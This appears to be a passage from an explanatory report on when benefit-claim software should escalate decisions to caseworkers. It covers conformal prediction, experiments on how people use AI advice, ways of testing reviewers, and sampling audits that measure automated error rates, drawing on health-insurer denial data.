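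Another remedy is to escalate a case to a person when two systems disagree. This misses errors that both systems make, and the second system can introduce new ones. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) had a language-model agent investigate 60 cases that a conventional classifier had already scored. The classifier alone was right on 43. The agent reversed eight of its decisions, two correctly and six wrongly, which reduced the total to 39. An escalation rule based mainly on strong disagreement sent two cases to a person. Of the other 58, 39 (67.2%) were decided correctly. Even if the person got both escalated cases right, the total would be 41, two fewer than with the classifier alone.

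A system can also reach different decisions on the same answer when its wording changes. Alsayed rewrote each interview answer in three styles and deferred all three versions if they led to different decisions. On the test set, this deferred 11 more decisions, ten of which had matched the reference. On the earlier set, 11 of the 26 extra deferred decisions had differed from the reference. The check can therefore find errors, but its value varied greatly between two similar samples.

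*Rules that force escalation* don't depend on confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes escalating a case if the estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible or it costs more than a set limit. *Governing the Edge* (2026) describes a prototype for commercial insurance that combines ten compliance rules with a confidence threshold of 0.80 and shows the underwriter the exact rule behind an escalation. The prototype's confidence score is a weighted average of three components, so 0.80 can't be read as an 80% chance of being right until someone has compared the scores with results.

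The SNAP office could escalate every refusal with overtime on the pay slips, every claim with a missing document and every claim affected by a recent change in the law. At the costs given earlier, this rule would save more than it costs if the software is wrong on more than 9% of the escalated claims. The rule would escalate the warehouse household's claim despite the software's 98% confidence, but it would escalate the fisherman's only if someone had anticipated a case like his.

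### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses reviewed cases to set a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. For yes-or-no claims and a 90% guarantee, it works like this:

1. Have reviewers settle 99 recent claims, chosen at random.
2. For each claim, calculate 1 minus the probability that the software gave to the correct answer. The result is high when the software was confidently wrong.
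3. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.60.
4. For a new claim, keep every answer with a probability of at least 1 − 0.60 = 40%.
5. If exactly one answer remains, the software decides. Otherwise a caseworker does.

If a claim has an 80% probability of approval, "approve" is the only answer that remains, so the software approves it. If the probability is 55%, both answers remain and the claim goes to a caseworker.

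The method guarantees that the answers kept will include the correct one for at least 90% of claims. If the new claim comes from the same source as the other 99, its own result from step 2 is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The scores don't need to be calibrated, but the claims must be *exchangeable*, which means that shuffling the old and new ones together wouldn't change the probabilities.

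The 90% figure applies to all claims, including those that go to caseworkers. When the software keeps both possible answers for a claim, that claim always counts as a success, since one of the answers must be right. If the software keeps both answers for 500 of 1,000 claims, all 100 permitted failures could fall among the other 500, and it could be wrong on 20% of the claims it decides.

Some related methods apply the guarantee to the automated decisions themselves. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) limits the error rate among the labels that a machine assigns alone, and kept it to 5.0% in a test on images. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) guarantees a chosen rate of agreement with people. On one set of chatbot comparisons, using models that are now old, the method decided almost 80% of the cases and matched people's judgments in over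 80% of those.

An overall guarantee can also hide failures on the cases that matter most. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined a system that predicted which lung cancer patients would die within two years and cleared the rest without review. Of 123 patients, 28 died. After the researchers recalibrated the scores to match the death rate, the share of patients needing review fell from 100% to 42.5%, and overall conformal coverage (the share of cases where the correct answer was kept) stayed at 91%. But the system cleared 39% of the patients who died. The guarantee allows this because it permits failures in 10% of all cases. If all those failures fall on the 22.8% of patients who die, the method protects only 1 − 0.10/0.228 = 56% of them.

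Setting a separate threshold for each outcome cut the 39% to 1.7%, but 95.6% of patients then needed review. The samples used to set the threshold contained too few deaths, about seven on average, when a 90% guarantee needs at least nine reviewed cases of the rare outcome. A 99% guarantee needs 99. If only 5% of a benefit office's claims were of the kind it most wanted to catch, it would have to review about 2,000 random claims to find 99. The cancer figures come from one small group of past patients, and the recalibration made almost no difference with a second prediction model, so the 39% is not a general estimate.

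Drift breaks the exchangeability condition. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, used data from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic to set thresholds for eight supply-chain tasks, aiming to keep the correct answer in 90% of cases. On later orders, the share of cases where the correct answer was kept fell by only 0.1 percentage points on one task but by more than 70 on three, in the worst case from 90.8% to 13.7%. On two of those three tasks, the model had relied most heavily on document numbers, which were different in new documents. The eight tasks had between 13 and 459 possible answers, so the size of these falls doesn't apply to yes-or-no claims.

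Standard drift tests detected drift on all eight tasks, including the one that barely changed, so they barely helped predict which would fail. Retraining every quarter recovered 19 points on one of the three worst tasks and 2 on another. A method that adjusts the threshold as results come in restored much of the lost coverage, but on one task it did so by keeping at least 74% of the 459 possible answers. The equivalent on a yes-or-no claim is to keep both answers, which sends the claim to a caseworker.

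## Finding out what people do with escalated cases

The threshold formula includes the chance that a caseworker gets an escalated claim wrong. The examples so far assumed this was 4%, but a real office has to measure it. Caseworkers usually see the software's proposed decision before they make their own, so their accuracy depends on how they respond to that proposal as well as how well they know the rules.

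### How a review goes wrong

A reviewer can accept a wrong proposal or change a correct one. Four habits lead to these mistakes:

- Default agreement: the reviewer approves whatever the software proposes without forming a view of their own.
- Mistaken overrides: the reviewer trusts their own judgment too much, or the software too little, and replaces a correct proposal.
- Reduced effort: the reviewer checks less when the software reports high confidence.
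- Missed rare errors: so few proposals are wrong that the reviewer stops expecting one.

An office needs to know which of these problems it has, because a remedy for one can make another worse. Telling caseworkers to be more sceptical may reduce default agreement but lead to more mistaken overrides.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises research from before 2025, which found people both too trusting and too distrustful of algorithms. In a 2015 study, people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake discounted its forecasts even when it still outperformed the human alternative. In studies of automation bias, people missed a system's errors even though they had the information to spot them. Sele and Chugunova reported in 2024 that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. But a 2020 study of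 child welfare hotlines found that staff were less likely to follow a risk score when the one on their screen was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid US adults to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. (The figures here are from their August 2026 version.) Participants saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and they could search the web before answering. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and a chance to win $20. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment ran in 2024. It had no internet access, and the researchers had calibrated its estimates.

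In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each, always with the AI's estimate in view. The researchers then plotted how often people were right at each level of the estimate. These are four points on that curve:

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | People who saw the estimate were right | Following the AI would be right |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 50% | 62% | 50% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
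| 81% | 79% | 81% |

People were right more often than the AI when its estimate was between 33% and 69%, and less often outside that range. Over all the statements, people were right 73.5% of the time and the AI alone would have been right 73.3%, so a manager who compared only those averages would think it made no difference who decided.

An office with such a curve can predict how well a division of work between caseworkers and software will perform before trying it. Suppose software is 50% confident in its decisions on 400 of 1,000 claims and 90% confident on the other 600, and is right at those rates. Caseworkers who see these confidence figures get 62% of the first group right and 85% of the second. If caseworkers decided every claim, they would get 248 + 510 = 758 right. If software decided every claim, it would get 200 + 540 = 740 right. If caseworkers decided the 400 uncertain claims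 and software decided the rest, the total would be 248 + 540 = 788.

This calculation assumes that people are equally accurate at a given estimate whatever other cases they receive. The second stage tested the assumption on 2,000 new people, who judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five arrangements:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |
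| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rounded estimates | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the exact estimate | 72.3% |
| People decide everything without an estimate | 68.9% |

All five results were within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions from the first stage. The largest miss was for people without an estimate, who did better than predicted, probably because statements on which the AI was confident were also somewhat easier for people.

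The AI's advice raised the accuracy of people who had to decide every statement by 3.5 points, but they still did slightly worse than the AI would have done alone. Advice on the uncertain statements raised the accuracy of the whole arrangement by only 0.2 points, which could easily be luck. People learn little from an estimate near 50%. If the same is true of benefit claims, an office would lose almost no accuracy by hiding the software's proposed decision on escalated claims, as long as caseworkers still received the figures the software had taken from the documents.

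The participants were members of the public who spent about 45 seconds on each statement. No household depended on their answers, and they had no legal duty to give reasons. They also saw the correct answer after every statement, whereas a caseworker may never learn which decisions were wrong. The curve could be quite different in a benefit office, but the method for drawing it would be the same.

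### Why people did worse than the AI's advice

On the statements where the AI was confident, the participants did worse than the AI because they overrode it too often. Default agreement was not their main problem, since they would have matched the AI on those statements if they had copied every estimate.

The main cause was overconfidence. Participants were wrong about 16% of the statements they called definitely true and 29% of those they called definitely false. Correcting their excessive faith in their own information would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. Teaching people how good the AI was would therefore have left most of the problem uncorrected. Showing them their own past mistakes might work better, although the experiment didn't test this.

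Participants also made less effort when the AI's estimate was confident, spending about 40% less time on statements it rated at 100% than on those it rated at 50%. The statements with confident estimates may have been easier, so comparing people who saw the estimate with people who didn't is a better test. Seeing the estimate cut the time spent by seven seconds on statements rated above 75%, but by only one second on those rated between 25% and 75%.

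The lost effort did limited damage, mostly on statements the AI rated below 25%, where people became 2.7 points less likely to reach the right answer from their own information. On the other statements, there was almost no change. A short review is therefore a reason to look more closely at a caseworker's decisions, but not proof that they are worse.

### Predictions for a stronger model

The researchers also estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. They had both models assess 5,000 of the statements, with web access for Sol, and combined the new estimates with the 2024 curve of human accuracy.

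| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything with its estimate | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of the work | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that people decide in that division | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With Sol, the best division of work is less than half a point more accurate than full automation. People still decide about one statement in seven, but most of these are near the edge of the 33–69% range, where people and the AI are about equally accurate. Having people decide every statement would reduce accuracy by more than three points.

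Suppose a benefit office had the same percentages, with 10,000 claims a month and reviews at $12 each. With GPT-4o, 4,550 reviews would prevent about 230 errors, for $237 each. With Sol, 1,390 reviews would prevent about 40, for roughly $420 each. If an error costs $240, as in the earlier examples, reviews would barely cover their cost with the older model and would not cover it with the newer one.

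However, nobody gave Sol's estimates to real participants. People who know that a model is usually right might check it less, or override it less often when it is confident, and either would change the curve. The researchers also examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous reference answers. If that share is typical, Sol was truly wrong on only about 5% of statements, and the comparison with people is less certain than the table suggests.

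### What professionals add

Radiologists also failed to make good use of advice, but for different reasons. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 of them read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The paper is recent, but its first version dates from 2023 and the AI from 2019, so its results are historical. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. Predictions made with high confidence improved diagnoses, and uncertain ones made them worse.

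The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight. They also treated it as independent of their own opinion, although both came from the same X-ray. A caseworker could make the second mistake with a pay slip. Suppose that, before anyone reads the slip, a household is as likely to qualify as not. The caseworker reads it and puts the chance that the household qualifies at 80%, and the software gives the same estimate. If the two estimates were independent, the odds would be 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the software read the same slip in the same way, its estimate adds no information and the chance is still 80%.

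Giving radiologists the patient's clinical history did improve their diagnoses. The AI had no access to the history, so this was new information rather than a second reading of the same image. Evidence from lending fits this pattern. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a study of small-business loans, found that loan officers added more to the profits achieved by the AI's recommendations when they used soft information (knowledge that is hard to put into numbers), and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's.

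An older randomised experiment reached a similar result. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) studied 428 firms that sold goods to other businesses on credit and used a model's recommended credit limits. A random half of the firms got a slider to adjust each limit. Their customers' later payment behaviour and credit scores improved more than those of the other firms' customers. But the reduction in risk came only from customers that were private companies with no public accounts or social media presence, about which the model presumably knew least. Where firms were competing for a customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but gained more sales, so they may have been pursuing sales rather than misjudging the risk. A caseworker with a long queue may likewise have reasons unrelated to the claim for overriding a recommendation or accepting it.

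Showing reviewers the AI's reasons may help them choose which proposals to change. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025) describes field experiments at a Chinese microlender. When evaluators had about 70 facts on each applicant, 10.6% of the loans they approved on their own ended in default. The default rate was 5.2% for AI alone and 3.1% for evaluators who saw the AI's decisions with explanations. But a group could also lower its default rate by refusing more applicants, without judging them better, and the school's account doesn't give approval rates.

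Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) is an interview with Tian Lu, one of the researchers, about a later lending experiment. Evaluators who could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation disagreed with it about as often as those who couldn't, but their overrides were more accurate because they could notice when the factors contradicted one another. Lu says that people and the algorithm together rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more risky ones, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. The interview gives no figures, so the size of the gain is unclear.

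Human involvement can also be harmless but not very useful. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) found that giving a banker the final say over AI investment advice at a large European savings bank did not reduce the quality of the advice.

### An experiment in college admissions

Lee and colleagues tested whether an arbitrary difference in a score changes an expert's decision. A selective US university used a model to score applicants from 1 to 10, to guide which applications got attention. For the 2022 admissions cycle, the researchers built two models of similar accuracy from slightly different past data. The models gave different scores to 14,305 of 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score admissions officers would see.

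Applicants whose higher score was displayed were admitted 0.42 percentage points more often, which is not distinguishable from zero. The confidence interval rules out an effect larger than about one percentage point, so the officers were not simply following the score. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so an effect of one percentage point, which the experiment can't rule out, would raise an applicant's chance by roughly a quarter.

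It is also unclear why the score had so little effect. Officers may have ignored it, or used it but disregarded small differences. They never learned that a second model disagreed, so the study does not show how people react when software displays its uncertainty. The university presented the score as a rough signal, not a recommendation. A benefit system that displays "refuse" with a button to confirm could have far more influence.

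### When errors are rare

The software is usually wrong on many of the claims it escalates. In the first example, it would have been wrong on 30% of them, so a caseworker who reviewed 15 a day would see four or five wrong proposals. Errors are much rarer when the law requires a person to confirm decisions on which the software is confident. In the earlier example of such a law, caseworkers had to make 2,400 refusals that the software could have made alone. If 3% of those refusals are wrong, a caseworker who reviews 15 a day sees a wrong one about every two days.

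Suppose caseworkers wrongly overturn 2% of the correct refusals, and compare an attentive team with one that has stopped expecting errors:

| | Attentive team | Less attentive team |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals caught, out of 72 | 58 (80%) | 36 (50%) |
| Correct refusals overturned, out of 2,328 | 47 | 47 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 61 | 83 |
| Net benefit after $28,800 of review costs | $9,100 | −$10,400 |

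The last row uses the earlier costs of $900 for a false denial and $300 for a false approval. The less attentive team leaves more errors than the 72 it started with. Its reviews still prevent more harm than they cause, because false denials cost more than false approvals, but the net savings don't cover the caseworkers' time.

A caseworker who confirmed all 2,400 refusals without opening a file would be right 97% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor test of a reviewer when errors are rare, so the office should measure the share of wrong proposals the reviewer catches.

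Older evidence suggests that better software can make reviewers less attentive. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua argues that people have less reason to make an effort as AI improves, and tests this on 181 professional recruiters reviewing résumés. According to Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking paper, more precise AI assessments reduced effort by nearly 40%, and overall accuracy was higher with a less precise AI. This supports the concern about rare errors only indirectly, because the experiment varied the AI's overall quality, not just how often it made errors.

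### Why an override rate is not enough

Many offices already record how often reviewers change the software's proposal. Suppose two caseworkers each review 200 escalated claims, and 60 of the software's proposals in each set are wrong.

| | Caseworker A | Caseworker B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 40 (20%) | 40 (20%) |
| Wrong proposals corrected | 36 | 12 |
| Correct proposals changed | 4 | 28 |
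| Override accuracy | 90% | 30% |
| Share of wrong proposals caught | 60% | 20% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 28 | 76 |

Their override rates are identical, but A removes more than half of the errors while B adds 16. In Lu's later experiment, a manager who watched only the override rate would also have missed the improvement from showing people the AI's reasons.

*Override accuracy*, the share of overrides that were correct, is more informative but doesn't count the errors a caseworker misses. A third caseworker who made only two overrides, both correct, would score 100% but leave 58 errors uncorrected. To find the share of errors caught, the office must also sample accepted proposals, as in the test suggested for VA.

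The ideal override rate also changes with the software. If an update reduced the wrong proposals from 60 to 20, a perfect reviewer's override rate would fall from 30% to 10%. To meet a manager's fixed target of 20%, the reviewer would then have to make 20 mistaken overrides.

### How to test reviewers

An office can test its reviewers with four measurements taken during ordinary work:

1. On a random share of escalated claims, record the caseworker's decision before showing the software's proposal, then let them revise it.
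2. Mix in closed cases with known answers, including some on which the software was wrong.
3. Track the time spent on each review, the documents opened and the accuracy of overrides.
4. Have a second caseworker decide a random sample blind, without seeing the software's proposal or the first caseworker's decision.

Recording the first decision separates what caseworkers know from what the advice does to them. Suppose they decide 400 claims this way, and senior reviewers settle the correct answers:

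| | Right after seeing the proposal | Wrong after seeing the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 332 | 8 |
| Wrong before | 20 | 40 |

Accuracy rose from 340 of 400 (85%) to 352 (88%). The advice corrected 20 decisions and introduced errors in eight others. If advice made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 28 tries. Had it introduced 20 errors as well, the office could hide the proposal without reducing accuracy.

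In one design of their radiology experiment, Agarwal and colleagues also collected unaided diagnoses first, and they found no sign that the order of the readings affected diagnostic quality. Still, some caseworkers may defend an answer once they have written it down. If the office uses this step on only a random share of claims, it can check whether final decisions on those claims are better or worse than on the rest.

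An office can measure the share of errors its caseworkers catch by giving them closed cases with known answers. These test cases should look like ordinary work, and the office must make sure that no test decision reaches a real household. Staff should know that tests take place but not which files are tests. If a caseworker catches 20 of 25 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a standard error of 8 percentage points. If a team of five catches the same share of 125 planted errors, the standard error is 3.6 points.

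Planting many errors at once can make reviewers look better than they are. A caseworker who confirms 300 refusals a month, 3% of them wrong, normally sees nine errors. Adding 25 in one month would almost quadruple that number and probably make the caseworker more alert. Adding two a month would leave the work nearly unchanged, but collecting enough results for one person would take about a year.

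Time records are most useful in comparisons. If caseworkers spend 24 minutes on files the software scores at 70% but 5 minutes on equally long files it scores at 89%, they may be relying on the score. The office can then check whether they also miss more planted errors in the high-scoring files.

Blind repeats can reveal default agreement before anyone settles the correct answers. Suppose caseworkers who see the software's proposal agree with it on 90% of a random sample, while colleagues who don't see it agree with it on 75% of the same claims. If the office assigned the claims at random, the 15-point gap is an estimate of how much seeing the proposal increases agreement with it. Senior reviewers can then decide the claims on which the two caseworkers differ, to find out whether seeing the proposal makes decisions more or less accurate. At $12 and 24 minutes each, 100 blind repeats a month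 would cost $1,200 and take 40 of a five-person team's 600 review hours.

The results can change the threshold considerably. If caseworkers turn out to be wrong on 12% of escalated claims instead of 4%, the 91% threshold from earlier falls to 83%, and the office should review fewer claims. Before lowering the threshold, the office should look at the claims its caseworkers got wrong. If most of those files lacked evidence, giving caseworkers time to phone employers may reduce errors more than any change to the threshold.

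## Finding the errors nobody escalated

Testing reviewers covers only the claims that reach them. Suppose a state agency makes 1,000,000 benefit decisions a year, and software makes 900,000 of them alone. If 0.5% of the software's decisions are wrong, it makes 4,500 unescalated errors a year, or about 18 every working day. None of these errors triggers an alert, because the software rated its confidence as high in each case. Managers could see short queues, careful caseworkers and a steady escalation rate all year without learning about the errors.

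### What a falling escalation rate can mean

Suppose the agency escalated 150,000 claims last year and, after a software update, 100,000 this year. At $12 a review, the reduction saves $600,000. The updated software may be more accurate, or it may only assign higher confidence to its decisions without making fewer errors.

| | Last year | This year, if the software is more accurate | This year, if it is only more confident |
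|---|---|---|---|
| Claims escalated | 150,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Decided by software alone | 850,000 | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| Unescalated errors | 4,250 | 4,500 | 14,250 |
| Error rate of automated decisions | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.6% |

The last column assumes that the software gets 20% of the 50,000 newly automated claims wrong, which is 10,000 errors. At a 4% error rate, caseworkers would have made 2,000. The additional 8,000 errors cost $1.92 million at $240 each, more than three times the saving on reviews. Yet the escalation rate is 10% in both versions of this year.

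A small test can show whether the software has improved or only become more confident. The agency runs the old version on this year's claims, picks out those that the old version would have escalated but the new one decided, and has caseworkers review a random sample of 100. About 20 of those decisions will be wrong if the software has only become more confident, and probably none if it has improved.

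The rate can also fall because this year's claims are easier, or because the routing is broken. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the US Department of Health and Human Services Office of Inspector General, describes a routing failure at one health insurer. When a provider with several taxpayer numbers requested payment, staff were supposed to choose the right number, but because of a programming mistake the system never sent them those requests. It chose the wrong number for a physical therapy provider, which made the provider appear to be outside the insurer's network, and the insurer refused to pay $108. The insurer discovered the mistake only when the inspectors asked for the file, and it told them that 163 other requests might have the same error.

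### How many decisions to audit

The direct way to find unescalated errors is to have people decide a random sample of automated cases again. This may be less common than one would expect. Stacie Sutter, the billing executive who described how insurers' software routes requests, told TechTarget that physicians don't review a random sample of the requests that software approves.

A small audit that finds no errors is weak evidence that errors are rare. If the true error rate is 0.5%, a random sample of 300 decisions has a 0.995³⁰⁰ = 22% chance of containing no errors. At a rate of 0.99%, the chance is still 5%. By the usual 95% standard, a clean sample of 300 therefore can't rule out an error rate near 1%, or about 9,000 errors among the 900,000 decisions. A shortcut, the *rule of three*, puts the highest plausible error rate after *n* clean cases at about 3/*n*, which gives the same 1% here.

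Estimating the rate takes far more cases than setting a limit on it. To measure a rate *p* to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence, the agency needs:

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

For a rate of 0.5% and a margin of 0.1 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.004975 / 0.000001, or about 19,100 cases.

| What the agency wants to establish | Cases to review |
|---|---|
| The rate is below 1%, if the sample is clean | 300 |
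| The rate is below 0.5%, if the sample is clean | 600 |
| A rate of 0.5%, to within 0.2 points | 4,800 |
| A rate of 0.5%, to within 0.1 points | 19,100 |

The number of reviews needed hardly depends on the size of the caseload, so an agency with nine million automated decisions would also need about 19,100. At $12 and 24 minutes each, they would cost $229,200 and take 7,640 hours, more than a year's work for the five-person team in the earlier examples. An agency that only wants to know whether its error rate is nearer 0.5% or 1.5% can manage with a quarter as many reviews.

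Spreading the reviews over the year makes them more useful. At 1,600 reviews a month and an error rate of 0.5%, the agency would expect to find about eight errors a month. It could investigate whenever it finds 16 or more, which would happen by chance only about once in ten years. If a fault tripled the error rate for a whole month, the count would have a 97% chance of reaching 16.

### Auditors miss errors too

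The formula assumes that auditors are always right. If a sample of 19,100 decisions contains 95 errors and the auditors catch 80% of them, they report 76, a rate of 0.4%. The agency has to divide that rate by 0.8 to get the true rate of 0.5%.

False alarms distort the result more when errors are rare. If the same auditors wrongly fault one correct decision in 200, they add 95 imaginary errors to the 76 real ones and report 171, or 0.9%. With a catch rate *s* and a false alarm rate *f*, the correction is:

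true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Removing the false alarms is safer than correcting for them, and checking the 171 reported errors again costs only about $2,000. The health department's inspectors did something similar. When a physician thought that an insurer had denied necessary care, a panel of three physicians had to agree before the inspectors counted the denial as wrongful. When the first physician thought the care was unnecessary, the inspectors normally accepted the denial without a panel. This procedure guards well against false alarms but not against missed errors, so the inspectors' estimates of wrongful denials could be too low.

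The agency can estimate the catch rate by mixing files with known errors into the auditors' work, as it does with caseworkers. If auditors catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the catch rate is probably between 72% and 88%, and the corrected error rate is between 0.45% and 0.56%, before allowing for chance variation in which files were sampled. The planted errors have to be about as hard to spot as real ones, because an auditor who catches transposed digits may still miss misapplied rules.

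The total number of errors can also be estimated without planted files, by having two auditors check the same sample without conferring. If each reports 76 errors and 61 of these are the same, the second auditor has found 80% of the first one's errors. The second auditor's own 76 are therefore probably about 80% of the total, which would be about 95. This calculation assumes that the two auditors miss errors independently. If both learned the overtime rule from the same faulty manual, neither will report any overtime errors, and the estimate will leave them out.

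### Random, stratified and risk-based samples

A random sample of the whole caseload includes too few files from small groups to measure their error rates reliably. Suppose that 0.2% of the agency's automated decisions, or 1,800, concern people who receive their year's pay all at once, like the fisherman described earlier. A random sample of 2,000 would include about four of them. If the software gets 30% of this group wrong, it makes 540 errors there, 12% of the year's total. There is still a 24% chance that all four sampled files are correct.

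A *stratified sample* solves this by taking a set number of cases from each group. The agency then weights each group's error rate by the group's true size. Here it spends 300 of its 2,000 reviews on the small group:

| Group | Automated decisions | Reviewed | Errors found | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid once a year | 1,800 | 300 | 90 (30%) | 540 |
| Everyone else | 898,200 | 1,700 | 8 (0.47%) | 4,227 |
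| All | 900,000 | 2,000 | 98 | 4,767 (0.53%) |

The agency now knows the small group's error rate to within about 5 percentage points. It must apply the weighting, because the unweighted rate of 4.9% (98 errors in 2,000 files) is more than nine times too high.

Official audits use this method. The health department's inspectors sampled 50 denials from the two insurers with the most denials and 120 from the nine with the fewest, so each sampled denial represents 104 denials in the first group and 21 in the second. In unemployment insurance, the US Department of Labor samples three kinds of denial separately: those based on past earnings that were too low, on how the job ended, and on other reasons, such as not looking for work. Each state's sample includes at least 150 denials of each kind a year, according to *Workers Denied* (2025) by the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns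 for workers' rights.

From these samples, NELP calculates that between 9% and 19% of all denials were improper over ten years. Counting appeals could not have produced that range. But the samples for a single state are fairly small. With 150 files and an error rate of 12%, the margin of error is about 5 points either way, so a rise from 10% to 13% between two years could easily be due to chance.

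A *risk-based sample* consists of decisions where someone expects errors, such as confident refusals with overtime on the pay slips. It finds the most errors for the money. If the agency reviewed 2,000 such refusals and 200 were wrong, it could correct 200 households' claims, compared with about ten from a random sample of the same size. But the 10% error rate applies only to the refusals it chose to review, and can't be used to estimate the error rate among other decisions.

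| 2,000 reviews | Errors found in these examples | Can they estimate the overall rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Random | About 10 | Yes, roughly (0.24% to 0.92%) |
| Stratified | 98 | Yes, after weighting, and the small group's rate too |
| Risk-based | 200 | No |

A risk-based sample can estimate the overall error rate only if every decision has a known chance of selection, say one in ten for risky claims and one in 1,000 for the rest, so that the agency can weight the results. This makes it a stratified sample, grouped by risk. Both kinds of audit are useful, but their results should be reported separately. The federal agency that runs Medicare reviews samples of insurers' denials every year but does not calculate the rate of wrongful denials. The inspectors suggested that it also target services with a history of wrongful denials, because it would be more likely to find more of them there.

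### What appeals can reveal

People who lose money have a reason to look for errors, and the agency spends nothing to find the cases they appeal. The best recent US figures on appeals come from health insurance. In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests for prior authorization. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF.

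Insurers reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed, but only 11.5% of denials were appealed. They therefore reversed 9.3% of all denials (0.115 × 0.807) and upheld 2.2% on appeal, while nobody re-examined the remaining 88.5%. If each reversal counts as an error, the error rate of all denials is between 9.3%, if every unappealed denial was correct, and 97.8%, if every one was wrong. Even the 9.3% is uncertain, because an appeal may succeed by supplying documents missing from the original request, as KFF notes.

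A high reversal rate can't narrow that range, because the people who appeal are not typical. They may have stronger cases, or a doctor with time to write a letter. In WLRN's *The 'unintended consequences' of using AI in health insurance coverage decisions*, Jude Odu, who founded a company that analyses health plans, cites a lawsuit's allegation that nine in ten of one insurance algorithm's predictions are reversed when patients appeal. He concludes that the AI "is not doing a good job". He may be right, but the figure doesn't show it. If patients appealed 50 of 1,000 denials and won 45, the number of wrong denials could be anything from 45 to 995.

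The only way to measure how many denials are wrong, including those nobody appealed, is to sample the denials themselves. The health department's inspectors reviewed 247 prior authorization denials issued by 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers during one week of June 2019. They estimated that 13.3% of all such denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9% to 19.3%. According to an earlier report by the same office, insurers reversed about 75% of appealed denials in 2014–2016. The two figures cover different periods and different sets of denials, but using the reversal rate as an error rate would have given an estimate more than five times too high.

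The same audit found that insurers reversed only about 340 of the 1,630 wrong denials issued that week, or one in five, within three months. These reversals made up 2.8% of all denials. The insurers had reversed every wrong denial in the sample that someone appealed, so the errors left in place were the ones nobody had appealed.

The 13.3% is uncertain because insurers may add clinical criteria to Medicare's, such as an X-ray before a more expensive scan, and the HHS Office of Inspector General could not tell whether the government would consider every one of these denials improper. The result is also seven years old. The office's newer report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), covers requests for nursing facility care in June 2024. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials and won 95% of those appeals. The inspectors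 concluded that insurers had at first denied some patients necessary care and that the denials nobody appealed are a cause for concern, but they did not calculate an error rate.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has the most recent figures, which are for 2025 and cover the largest insurers in three markets. Medicaid is the public programme for people on low incomes, and the Marketplace sells individual plans under the Affordable Care Act.

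| Market | Standard requests denied | Appealed denials reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% |
| Federal Marketplace | 18% | 43% |

Medicare Advantage has the lowest denial rate and the highest reversal rate. More of its denials may be wrong, but its appeals also work differently. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, so the insurer has a reason to review the first appeal carefully. The other two markets have no automatic outside review. A reversal rate therefore depends on how carefully appeals are reviewed as well as on how many denials were wrong. ASHE, a society of hospital engineers, reports that reversal rates among rehabilitation facilities ranged from 14% to 86% in the inspectors' other 2026 study. An insurer with a low rate may be issuing sound denials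 or upholding bad ones.

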